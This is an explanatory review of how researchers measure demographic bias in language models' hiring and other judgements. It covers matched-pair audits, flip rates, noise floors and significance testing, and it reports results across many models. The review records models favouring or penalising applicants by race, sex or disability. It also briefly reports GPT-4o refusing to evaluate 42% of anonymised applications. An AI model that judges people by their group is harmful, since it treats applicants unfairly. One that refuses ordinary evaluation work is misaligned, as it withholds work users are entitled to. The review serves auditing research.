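# Demographic bias in language models' judgements about hiring, healthcare and politics

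## How demographic bias in a model's judgements is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. They then apply further techniques, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call post-training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it also shapes how the assistant treats people. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues regard post-training as the key to avoiding the overt discrimination of models that haven't had it, but they warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

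People now ask language models not only for facts but also for judgements, such as whether to interview an applicant, how urgently a patient needs a doctor, or whether a tax proposal is a good idea. These are called subjective tasks because they have no answer key that everyone accepts. Without one, researchers can't find bias in the ordinary way, by comparing a model's mistakes across groups. If a model marked arithmetic homework, a researcher could compare the number of mistakes it made on girls' papers and on boys' papers. But a researcher would have to settle who deserved an interview before counting a model's mistakes in choosing whom to interview.

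Researchers mostly measure bias by checking whether a model is consistent. In a matched-pair audit, they give the model two or more versions of one case, identical except for the person's race, sex or other group, and expect the same answer for each. They don't need to know the right answer to do this, but the audit doesn't reveal it either. If one version of an applicant scores 4 out of 5 and the other scores 3, the audit shows a difference but not which score is wrong. Researchers must also decide beforehand which facts should count. A patient's age or sex can properly change a medical decision, so in *Instability Floors*, which tests a system that makes emergency-care decisions, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) listed in advance the combinations of trait and decision where a difference might be clinically sound, and did not count those differences as evidence of bias.

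### Three meanings of bias

Fairness has several meanings. One is equal treatment of matched cases, and another is equal outcomes, where the same share of each group gets the interview or the hospital bed. Gaebler and colleagues applied both standards to 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score each applicant from 1 to 5 on a résumé and an interview transcript, then compared the groups' success rates. US regulators use this comparison to look for adverse impact, where one group's selection rate is far below another's. The results depended on the pass mark. When only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants, though the estimates were imprecise. At 4 or above, White applicants did better, and at 3 or above the groups were nearly level.

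Even a precise difference in scores would not have shown the cause, because the groups in the pool may have differed in their qualifications. So the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and ran them through eight models. Each version had the same qualifications, so any difference in scores had to come from the models. The female versions scored moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than the White ones.

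A model can pass the matched test and still produce unequal outcomes. Gaebler and colleagues describe a system that removes names and pronouns before scoring applicants. Swapping the name would not change its scores, but they found that models could accurately infer applicants' race and gender from the rest of the file. Removing names and pronouns also barely changed the differences in success rates between groups.

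On questions of opinion, bias can also mean that a model's answers match some groups' views better than others'. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and a model endorses it 70% of the time regardless of who asks. A matched-pair audit would find no difference, but the model's endorsement rate matches the first group's support and is 30 percentage points above the second's. No single set of answers can match every group's views when the groups disagree.

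### Tests of human employers

The matched-pair audit is decades older than language models. By 1970, researchers in Britain were publishing studies that tested employers with invented job applications. Researchers in the United States often sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews instead, but no two actors are alike in everything an employer might notice, and the actors know the purpose of the study.

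Paper applications avoid both problems. For the experiment that later work treats as the model, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They usually sent four to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and chose at random which one of each kind would carry a distinctively African-American name. The name was the cue, meaning whatever tells the decision-maker the person's group. They picked names from Massachusetts birth records, tried them on people in public places in Chicago, and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many people did not connect with the expected race. Even so, some employers may have missed the signal, and most Black Americans do not have such a name. (Other cues for the same group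 can give different results, as a later section explains.)

Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. The gap, meaning the difference between two groups in the rate or average of an outcome, was 3.2 percentage points. This is a net figure, since some employers favoured Black applicants. Counted by advertisement, 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants, 3.5% favoured the Black applicants and 88% treated them equally, in most cases by calling nobody.

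Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to eight applications per job. They sent these in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers responded to 25.1% of the applications with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for the other details they had varied, they estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points.

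The better human benchmark is the 2.1-point racial gap reported in the original experiment's abstract, but later papers do not always quote it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 points for the same experiment and describes it as the gap after adjustment for employer and occupation. One of the original's tables does include a racial gap of 1.6, but it applies to a baseline type of applicant, a man under 40 with no clubs, pronouns or associate degree on the résumé. Adjusting for the employer should not change the gap much, since almost every job received as many Black as White applications. Averaging the gap firm by firm gives 1.9 points.

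The results of the two experiments differ more as ratios than in percentage points. White names brought 50% more callbacks in the first and 9% more contacts in the second, largely because the large companies in the second contacted a much larger share of applicants overall. Similarly, "50% more" in one study of models and "2 points" in another may describe gaps of similar size.

Researchers can control the comparison more tightly in one respect when they test language models instead of human employers. Applications sent to employers had to differ in schools, past jobs and layout, because identical ones would have aroused suspicion, and random assignment made the groups comparable only on average. With a model, researchers can submit the same document twice and change only the name. They can also submit it twice without any changes, which is important because a model's answers can vary even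 when the input is identical.

### Flips, gaps and McNemar's test

In a hypothetical audit, a researcher gives a model 1,000 pairs of résumés, identical within each pair except for the name, and asks whether to interview each applicant. The model gives the same answer for both résumés in 940 pairs. It recommends interviewing only the applicant with the first group's name in 40 pairs, and only the applicant with the second group's name in the other 20.

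If a model judges 1,000 matched pairs of cases that differ only in the person's demographic group, its answer might change with the group in 60 pairs, 40 in one direction and 20 in the other. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes in either direction, which here is 6%. The gap is the difference between the number of flips in each direction, divided by the number of pairs. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the gap here is only 2 percentage points.

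Could a lean of 40 to 20 be luck? McNemar's test answers this from the 60 flipped pairs alone, since the other 940 carry no information about which group the model favours. If the name made no difference, each flip would be as likely to fall one way as the other, and the split would be close to 30 and 30. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic, in the version that Gao and colleagues use, is

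(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is (|40 − 20| − 1)² / 60, or 361/60, which is about 6.0. Subtracting 1 makes a significant result slightly less likely. The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so the lean is statistically significant by the usual convention.

The test can miss biases that differ between jobs. If the model reliably preferred one group for some jobs and the other group for others, the flips could split 30 and 30, and the gap would be zero. Biases can cancel out in this way among human employers. Kline and colleagues found almost no average gap between men and women, but gaps at individual companies varied widely around zero (a standard deviation of 2.7 points), with some favouring men and some women.

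### The noise floor

The 6% flip rate may include applicants whose result changed by chance rather than because of their race. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. The noise floor is how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a model changes its decision when the case stays the same by running sixteen invented patient cases repeatedly through six models. For their main model, two runs of the same case led to different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across the six models, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Sixteen cases are few, and the figures for single decisions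 are rough, but the spread between models is too wide for this to explain. Setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero doesn't reliably remove the noise. It removed all disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed over the internet still changed its decision in 22 of 960 comparisons.

Suppose the noise floor in the invented audit is also 6%. The researcher should then expect about 60 flips in 1,000 pairs even if the names had no effect, so the flip rate is not evidence that they did. The 40-to-20 split is still evidence of an effect, because random changes should fall about equally on both sides.

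A model can also be biased when its flip rate is no higher than the floor. If the model says yes to one version with probability p and to the other with probability q, two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). A run of the first and a run of the second disagree with a probability equal to the average of those two floors plus (p − q)². With p at 0.9 and q at 0.8, the floors are 18% and 32%, and the expected flip rate is 26%. The change of name lowers the chance of an interview by ten percentage points but raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor. A researcher who measured the floor only on the second version would find the flip rate below it.

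Small effects spread over many cases barely change a flip rate. If a name shifted the chance of a yes by 2 percentage points in each of the 1,000 pairs, it would add less than one expected flip. If the same average gap came from 20 applicants whose outcome depended on the name alone, it would add 20.

### Many tests, and findings of no difference

A threshold that an unbiased model would cross by chance 5% of the time is reasonable for one test, but audits often run dozens, across several models, groups and decisions. In fourteen independent tests of unbiased models, there is about an even chance that at least one crosses the threshold. A correction for multiple comparisons sets a stricter threshold to account for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, so they required a probability below 0.36%. The invented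 result, at about 1.4%, passes as a single test but not as one of fourteen. Other corrections limit the share of false alarms among the positive findings. Kline and colleagues used one that held this share to 5% when they named 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, so they expected about one of the 23 to be a mistake.

Repeating a question can also make evidence look stronger than it is, because a hundred answers about the same patient are still evidence about only one patient. Young and Matthews used six patient cases in one part of *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They note that a test treating each case as one observation could never return a p-value below 0.031, however often they reran the model. No result could then remain significant after correction for the seven patient identities they compared with a White man.

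Finding no significant difference is weaker still as evidence of equality, since a small audit can miss a real gap. With 1,000 pairs and a 6% flip rate, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.2 points, so it would miss a gap the size of the human one more than one time in five. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin the researcher fixed in advance. Suppose the invented audit had produced 25 flips one way and 15 the other. McNemar's statistic would be about 2.0, well short of significance. But the range of gaps compatible with the data (the 90% interval, as is usual for this test) would run from just below zero to just above 2 points. The model would pass if the researcher had decided beforehand that gaps under 3 points were negligible, but would narrowly fail if the margin were 2 points.

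The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the choice of margin. Young and Matthews set it at one point on a 0–10 pain scale, half the change that doctors commonly treat as important to a patient, and at ten percentage points for the decision to give a strong opioid. They concede that one point is generous, because the benchmark comes from changes within individual patients with chronic pain rather than from differences between groups. In their larger study, they also report results for margins of a half and a quarter of a point.

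## Yes-or-no résumé screening by fourteen models

An employer can ask a language model to score job applicants, rank them or give a yes or no on each. Gao and colleagues tested yes-or-no answers from fourteen models, made by eight companies and dating from May 2023 to April 2026, and published the results in June 2026. They used 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, chosen to match the mix of large companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment on human employers. For each advertisement they wrote four pairs of applicant profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. This gave them 24,024 complete pairs for each model.

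Every model got the same instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word whether to advance the applicant to a phone screen (a short first call). The prompt gave the company's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advertisement, but no description of the work. The models saw and judged the two applicants in each pair separately.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated each answer as fixed. But they accessed the models over the internet, and Bellibatlu and colleagues had found that answers from models accessed this way can still vary at a temperature of zero. Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs of unchanged prompts, so their audit doesn't show how much the answers vary by chance.

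### GPT-3.5-turbo's gap

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model and the only one in the audit from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only to the applicant with the Black name. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The flip rate is 1,396 out of 24,024, or 5.8%. McNemar's statistic is (510 − 1)² / 1,396, about 186, when 3.84 would be enough for significance. Four pairs share each advertisement, so they are not fully independent of one another. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements, and the 95% range for the gap still ran only from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

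The figure is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap among human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment, but the resemblance is partly a coincidence. Those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91%. With that average and that gap, the model must have rejected about 8% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names, so a Black name raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter.

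### The thirteen later models

None of the later models significantly favoured White names. The table lists all fourteen in order of their race gap.

| Model | Said yes to | Yes to White name only (pairs) | Yes to Black name only (pairs) | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names | 0.11 for men |
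| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | 0.16 for Black names | 0.53 for women |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 for Black names | 0.68 for women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | 0.35 for Black names | 5.80 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | 0.37 for Black names | 0.03 for women |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | 0.40 for Black names | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
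| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | 0.70 for Black names | 0.41 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |

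The last seven race gaps, from GPT-4o-mini down, remain significant after correction for fourteen tests. The gaps for Gemini and Grok are significant only before the correction. For the other four later models, the 95% ranges are within three-quarters of a point of zero. These narrow ranges are much better evidence of near-equality than a non-significant result from a few hundred résumés, and they rule out a gap close to GPT-3.5-turbo's.

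The gap can be small even if the names affected many individual applicants. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7%, but the flips split almost evenly between the two directions. Without a noise floor, there is no way to tell how many of those flips the names caused and how many were noise.

### Gender

To test for gender bias, the researchers compared male and female names within each race, using 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men in 1,750 pairs and women in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the other twelve models significantly favoured women, or nine after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.80 percentage points is the largest of either kind in the audit.

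The gender results are harder to trust because some models' yes rates differed widely between the race and gender tests, though Gao and colleagues report using the same prompt and the same method of building profiles. GPT-oss-120b's yes rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and GPT-4o-mini's went from 48% to 57%. They don't explain these jumps, which are far bigger than any of the gaps they measured.

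They also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and they take this as a sign that a common mechanism in post-training shifted both preferences. They give no coefficient, but their published race and gender gaps yield a correlation of about 0.31 across the thirteen models, too weak to be statistically significant in so small a sample. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, the correlation falls to about −0.07, so among the twelve later models a larger preference for Black names does not go with a larger preference for women. Of these twelve, Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest race gap and a modest gender gap, and Claude 3 Haiku has the reverse.

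### The gaps in numbers of applicants

If 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants with matching profiles applied for these jobs, GPT-3.5-turbo would advance about 21 fewer Black applicants than White applicants to a phone screen, or one fewer for every 47 Black applicants. Llama-3.1-8B would advance 30 more Black applicants than White applicants, and GPT-4o-mini, which had the median gap among the thirteen later models, would advance about 6 more.

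Claude 3 Haiku would advance 58 more women than men per thousand. It approved only a quarter of applicants, so this difference is large in relative terms. About 28% of women and 22% of men would advance, which makes the men's rate 79% of the women's. US regulators treat a ratio of 80% or lower as particularly concerning, under a rule of thumb that Gaebler and colleagues describe, so this model would narrowly fail. No other gap in the audit comes close to that threshold.

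Percentage points also understate GPT-3.5-turbo's bias, because it answered yes for almost every candidate, which left little room for a gap between groups. Odds (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) correct for this. GPT-3.5-turbo's odds of a yes were about 30% higher for White names, while Llama-3.1-8B's were about 13% higher for Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the older model, therefore had the stronger bias when measured by odds, although its gap in percentage points was smaller.

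### Three other audits of GPT-3.5

Three other audits of GPT-3.5 did not find that it favoured White men, and their results also differ from one another. If the preference came from how developers built models in 2023, these audits should have found it too.

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, found no significant racial or gender gap in GPT-3.5, Google's Bard or Anthropic's Claude. They took 334 real résumés from information technology, teaching and construction, and gave each one a White woman's, a White man's, a Black woman's and a Black man's name in turn. Qualifications were therefore the same across the groups, which answers Gao and colleagues' objection that the effect of race would be hard to isolate because the résumés differed from one candidate to the next.

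The difference in tasks better explains the disagreement. Veldanda and colleagues asked whether a résumé was appropriate for a job category, such as teaching. The résumés were already labelled by category, so the answers could be checked, and GPT-3.5 got about 94% of them right. They then compared the share of suitable résumés that the model accepted from each group. A name has less chance to affect the answer when a résumé clearly fits the category than when the model must decide whom to call.

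The audit was also too small to find gaps of two or three points. Each racial group had between 204 and 240 résumés in a category, and the researchers used a test that ignored the matching. If a model accepted nine in ten résumés, such a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about eight points. The racial gaps they list for Claude 2 range from 3.1 to 4.1 points, larger than any in Gao and colleagues' audit, but none is statistically significant. The audit could detect big effects, such as the change of 11 to 26 points in Claude 2's acceptance rate caused by a sentence disclosing a pregnancy. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* contrasts this audit's null result on race and gender with another résumé audit, which found extensive racial and gender bias in the same version of GPT-3.5.

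In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for twenty entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random instead of making matched copies, and relied on the large sample to make the groups comparable. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

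Those differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can matter at a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with similar White men, 17 more Black women, 14 more White women and 14 fewer Black men would pass out of every thousand in each group. The pattern held when the prompt included a full job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

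So GPT-3.5 favoured women in this audit and men in Gao and colleagues' later audit. The audits agree better about Black men. Averaged over both sexes, An and colleagues' racial gap was only 0.07 points and not significant at the 5% level, because higher scores for Black women offset lower scores for Black men. Gao and colleagues matched the sexes within each racial pair but report the race gap only for men and women together, so a model in their table could favour Black names overall and still penalise Black men.

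Some evidence suggests this happens in later models. In the 2025 version of their study, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, all from 2024, and found differences of about 1 to 3 points in the chance of being hired. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary for VoxDev, reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men below White men. The penalty for Black men in most of these models is evidence against a general reversal from 2024 onwards.

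The results differed again on the teaching applications from Texas, where GPT-3.5, like most of the eight models Gaebler and colleagues tested, slightly favoured both women and minority applicants. The racial differences were weaker in the two Mistral models. Six of the eight models came out before 2024, so a preference for White men was not typical of 2023 models, at least on this task.

Gaebler and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to test whether their result depended on the set-up. They reworded the prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back. In other runs they left out the interview transcripts, dropped the written summary before the rating, told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The effect sizes changed modestly, but the pattern remained. The Wharton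 AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a later account of the same research, extends the finding to eleven models.

These checks rule out interview transcripts and a written summary as explanations for the conflict with Gao and colleagues, since the preference for minority applicants remained without them. The conflict could still come from the kind of job, the amount of detail in the résumé, the choice of names, the exact version of GPT-3.5, or the difference between a rating and a yes or no. No two of these audits differ in just one of those respects. The kind of judgement can matter, since models asked to suggest salaries have favoured men, as a later section describes.

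### Models that rank résumés

The strongest preference for White names comes from a different type of model, the embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three of these models. Instead of asking for yes-or-no answers, the researchers added names to more than 500 résumés, measured how close each résumé's numbers were to those of a job description, and kept the closest 10%.

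The researchers ran 27 tests of race, one for each combination of nine occupations and three models. White names were significantly over-represented among the selected résumés in 85% of the tests, and Black names in about 9%. The models favoured men in 52% of the gender tests and women in 11%. When the researchers compared only Black men with White men, the models favoured White men in all 27 tests. These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. The 85% therefore measures how often the models preferred White names, not how strongly, and can't be compared with a gap of 2 points.

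The direction of the bias also depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, roughly in line with the ratio of White to Black Americans. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to White names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names won 52% of the tests and White names 22%. The models may therefore have been reacting to a name's rarity as much as to race. Real applicants with distinctively Black names would still be at a disadvantage, because those names are rarer.

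These models date from about the same time as the earliest of Gao and colleagues' later models, yet they favoured White names in the main experiment. Their final training mostly taught them to match related texts, whereas the chat models learned to behave as assistants. This fits the idea that assistant training changed the direction of the bias, but the two studies also differ in almost every other way.

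*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a recruitment-screening model called JEV, still found small but measurable biases, particularly from names. It covered 572 CVs but used only two names per group, so part of the result could reflect a single name rather than the group.

### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models learned a preference for White applicants from their training text, that later post-training pushed models towards minority names, and that better methods then brought them back towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. Other companies' models do not show the return towards neutrality. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

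The comparison between generations also rests on a single old model, GPT-3.5-turbo. It differs from the other thirteen in its training text, size and 91% yes rate as well as its post-training, and any of these could have produced the difference. Most importantly, the researchers never compared a model before and after post-training. They also switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family, so the result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold when it reasons before answering. The audit used only one wording of the prompt, and the next section describes larger gaps after researchers added details about real companies.

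Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, did make that comparison. They matched ten post-trained models with versions that had only learned to predict text. Each model chose between two résumés side by side, 70,800 times across 177 occupations, with race, sex and disability stated outright. (*Fragile preferences* shows that the order of the candidates can sway such choices heavily, but Wang and colleagues randomised it.)

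The models without post-training slightly favoured Black candidates, whose odds of being chosen were about 2% higher than those of otherwise identical White candidates. In the post-trained versions, the difference was about 10%. The advantage for women rose from about 3% to 13%. A 10% increase in the odds turns a 50% chance of being chosen into about 52%. Post-training thus enlarged an existing preference, which supports half of Gao and colleagues' explanation and counts against the other half.

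Even the increase after post-training may have little to do with race. The models without post-training chose almost at random and barely responded to qualifications. Post-training made them respond far more strongly to everything on the résumé, including education, experience and grades. Wang and colleagues estimate that being Black had about the same effect as 0.9 extra years of education before post-training and 1.0 years after it, so race gained almost no weight relative to education.

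Post-training also did not help every disadvantaged group. It raised the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3% of the odds to about 8%. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the training examples for Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. Among the safety examples, those that argued for equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race. This may help explain the larger penalty, but the researchers did not test whether retraining a model with more such examples would reduce it.

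These results don't settle what caused the reversal between 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5-turbo had already been through post-training, so if post-training explains the reversal, companies must have changed how they did it. The text-only version of a 2023 model might have favoured White names, or its post-training might have worked differently. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because all ten of their pairs come from 2024 or later.

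## Résumé screening with real company details

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the prompt in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They started with models that showed almost no racial gap in a simple test. When they added a company's name and a description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. These gaps favoured Black and female candidates, as they do in most models released after 2023.

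### The models, résumés and instructions

The researchers tested four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. They also tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter: Mistral Small 24B and Google's Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B.

The study used 120 of the real information-technology résumés that Veldanda and colleagues had used, but left out the nine longest for most tests. Each of the remaining 111 had four versions, with the name and pronouns of a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. The model was asked whether to interview the candidate. Each race gap was therefore calculated from about 222 matched pairs, far fewer than in Gao and colleagues' audit.

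Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias:

- a short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, and that the employer doesn't want political bias either
- a plea, which Tamkin and colleagues had written for an earlier study, that it is "really really important" to ignore demographic traits, with an explicit ban on favouring disadvantaged groups as well as on penalising them
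- a request to look for hidden assumptions, and to check that any requirement the applicant fails to meet is truly necessary for the job
- a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring, with a warning that a language model may favour one group "even with good intentions"

Karvonen and Marks ran each test once with each of the four instructions and averaged the four gaps. They calculated the margins of error as if each run had used different résumés. Because all four runs used the same résumés, the true margins are probably wider, though at most about twice as wide.

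### What the company details changed

For the main test, the researchers told the models that Meta was hiring for mid-level information-technology jobs in three locations, and pasted in a long extract from Meta's careers page. The table gives the average gaps, in percentage points, before and after they added these details. The gaps favour Black or female candidates unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Race gap, simple test | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, simple test | Gender gap, Meta |
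|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 for men | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7 for White names | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With the Meta details, all 28 combinations of seven models and four instructions favoured Black names, and 25 favoured women. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to attribute to chance, even if the size of any one gap is uncertain. The racial gap for a single instruction was as large as 15 points. The claim that the simple test showed no bias does not hold for GPT-4o, which favoured women by nearly 4 points in that test.

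Part of the increase arose because the models were stricter when given the Meta details. They accepted 40% to 83% of candidates, compared with 75% to 95% in the simple test, which left more room for a gap. But the bias also grew when measured by odds. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of accepting a candidate were about 9% higher for Black names in the simple test and about 50% higher with the Meta details. With those details, Mistral accepted 34% of candidates with White names and 46% of those with Black names, a ratio of about 75%, which fails the regulators' 80% rule of thumb.

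None of the four instructions prevented the gaps. Averaged over the seven models, the racial gap ranged from 6.4 points with Tamkin and colleagues' plea to 8.4 with the three-paragraph statement, even though both expressly rule out favouring minorities. The published tables cover only prompts that contain one of the instructions, so they don't show whether the gaps would have been larger or smaller without them.

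When the prompt included the Meta details, asking the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering made the racial gap much smaller. It fell to almost nothing for Gemini, but GPT-4o still favoured Black names by 3.9 points. Karvonen and Marks then added to the prompt that the job was highly competitive and only about the top 10% of candidates should get through. The racial gap rose to about 7 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they used instead of Claude Sonnet 4 because the latter rejected nearly everyone. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap in favour of women was even larger, at nearly 8 points each. The models did not keep to the 10% limit, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted about 62% of candidates.

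### Possible causes

Meta's careers page praises diverse backgrounds, which might have pushed the models towards minority candidates. To test this, the researchers deleted the page's closing section on accessibility and engagement, where most of that language appears, and reran the three commercial models. Gaps of similar size remained. Texts from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction, but they encourage diversity too, so the shortened Meta page is better evidence.

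Some readers suggested that the models were imitating how their training text portrays such companies. If that text portrays large technology firms as keen to hire minorities, a model imitating Meta's screening system would favour minority candidates, while a generic prompt would give no such cue. Karvonen found this plausible but had no good explanation for why asking for only the top 10% would also widen the gaps. A stronger test would use a company that people expect to favour White men, to see whether the gap reverses. Meta, General Motors and Palantir don't provide that contrast.

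Others objected that the prompts were not very realistic. A real advertisement mostly describes the work and its requirements, whereas these prompts described the company at length and the job in a few words. With so little detail about the job, a model may rely more on the candidate's name. Karvonen replied that the résumés covered such a wide range of skills and experience that most candidates would have been a poor match for any specific job, but agreed that detailed job descriptions were worth testing. An and colleagues found smaller gaps with full advertisements, which suggests that the concern is reasonable.

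### Instructions against bias in other tests

In small models, a fairness instruction can make bias worse. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assess invented job and university applications from people with Asian, Black, Latino or White names. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, so not every model prefers Black candidates.

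The bias score is the standard deviation of the decision across the four races, calculated for each set of qualifications and then averaged. It runs from 0, when decisions are identical, to 50, when two races always succeed and two always fail. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its hiring score from 8.6 to 20.3. Other wordings brought the score to zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant. Llama, by contrast, accepted almost everyone. A bias score therefore means little without the model's acceptance rate.

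Larger and newer models seldom break down like this, but instructions still do not work reliably. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese-language résumés and prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the few 2026 models in this research. The models scored each candidate from 1 to 10 for a job at an invented Japanese company. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. The researchers tried only one wording of an instruction to disregard names and gender completely. With it, the difference was 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

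Removing the names eliminated the gap, because nothing else differed between the male and female versions. Real applications contain other clues, such as hobbies and languages, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) shows that these can still produce bias. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the applications in which a placeholder replaced the name.

*RupeeBias* (2026), which tested economic guidance for people in India, had more encouraging results. Asking for a fair and unbiased response usually reduced demographic differences, although it increased them for some models, including GLM 5.1.

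### Colleges instead of names

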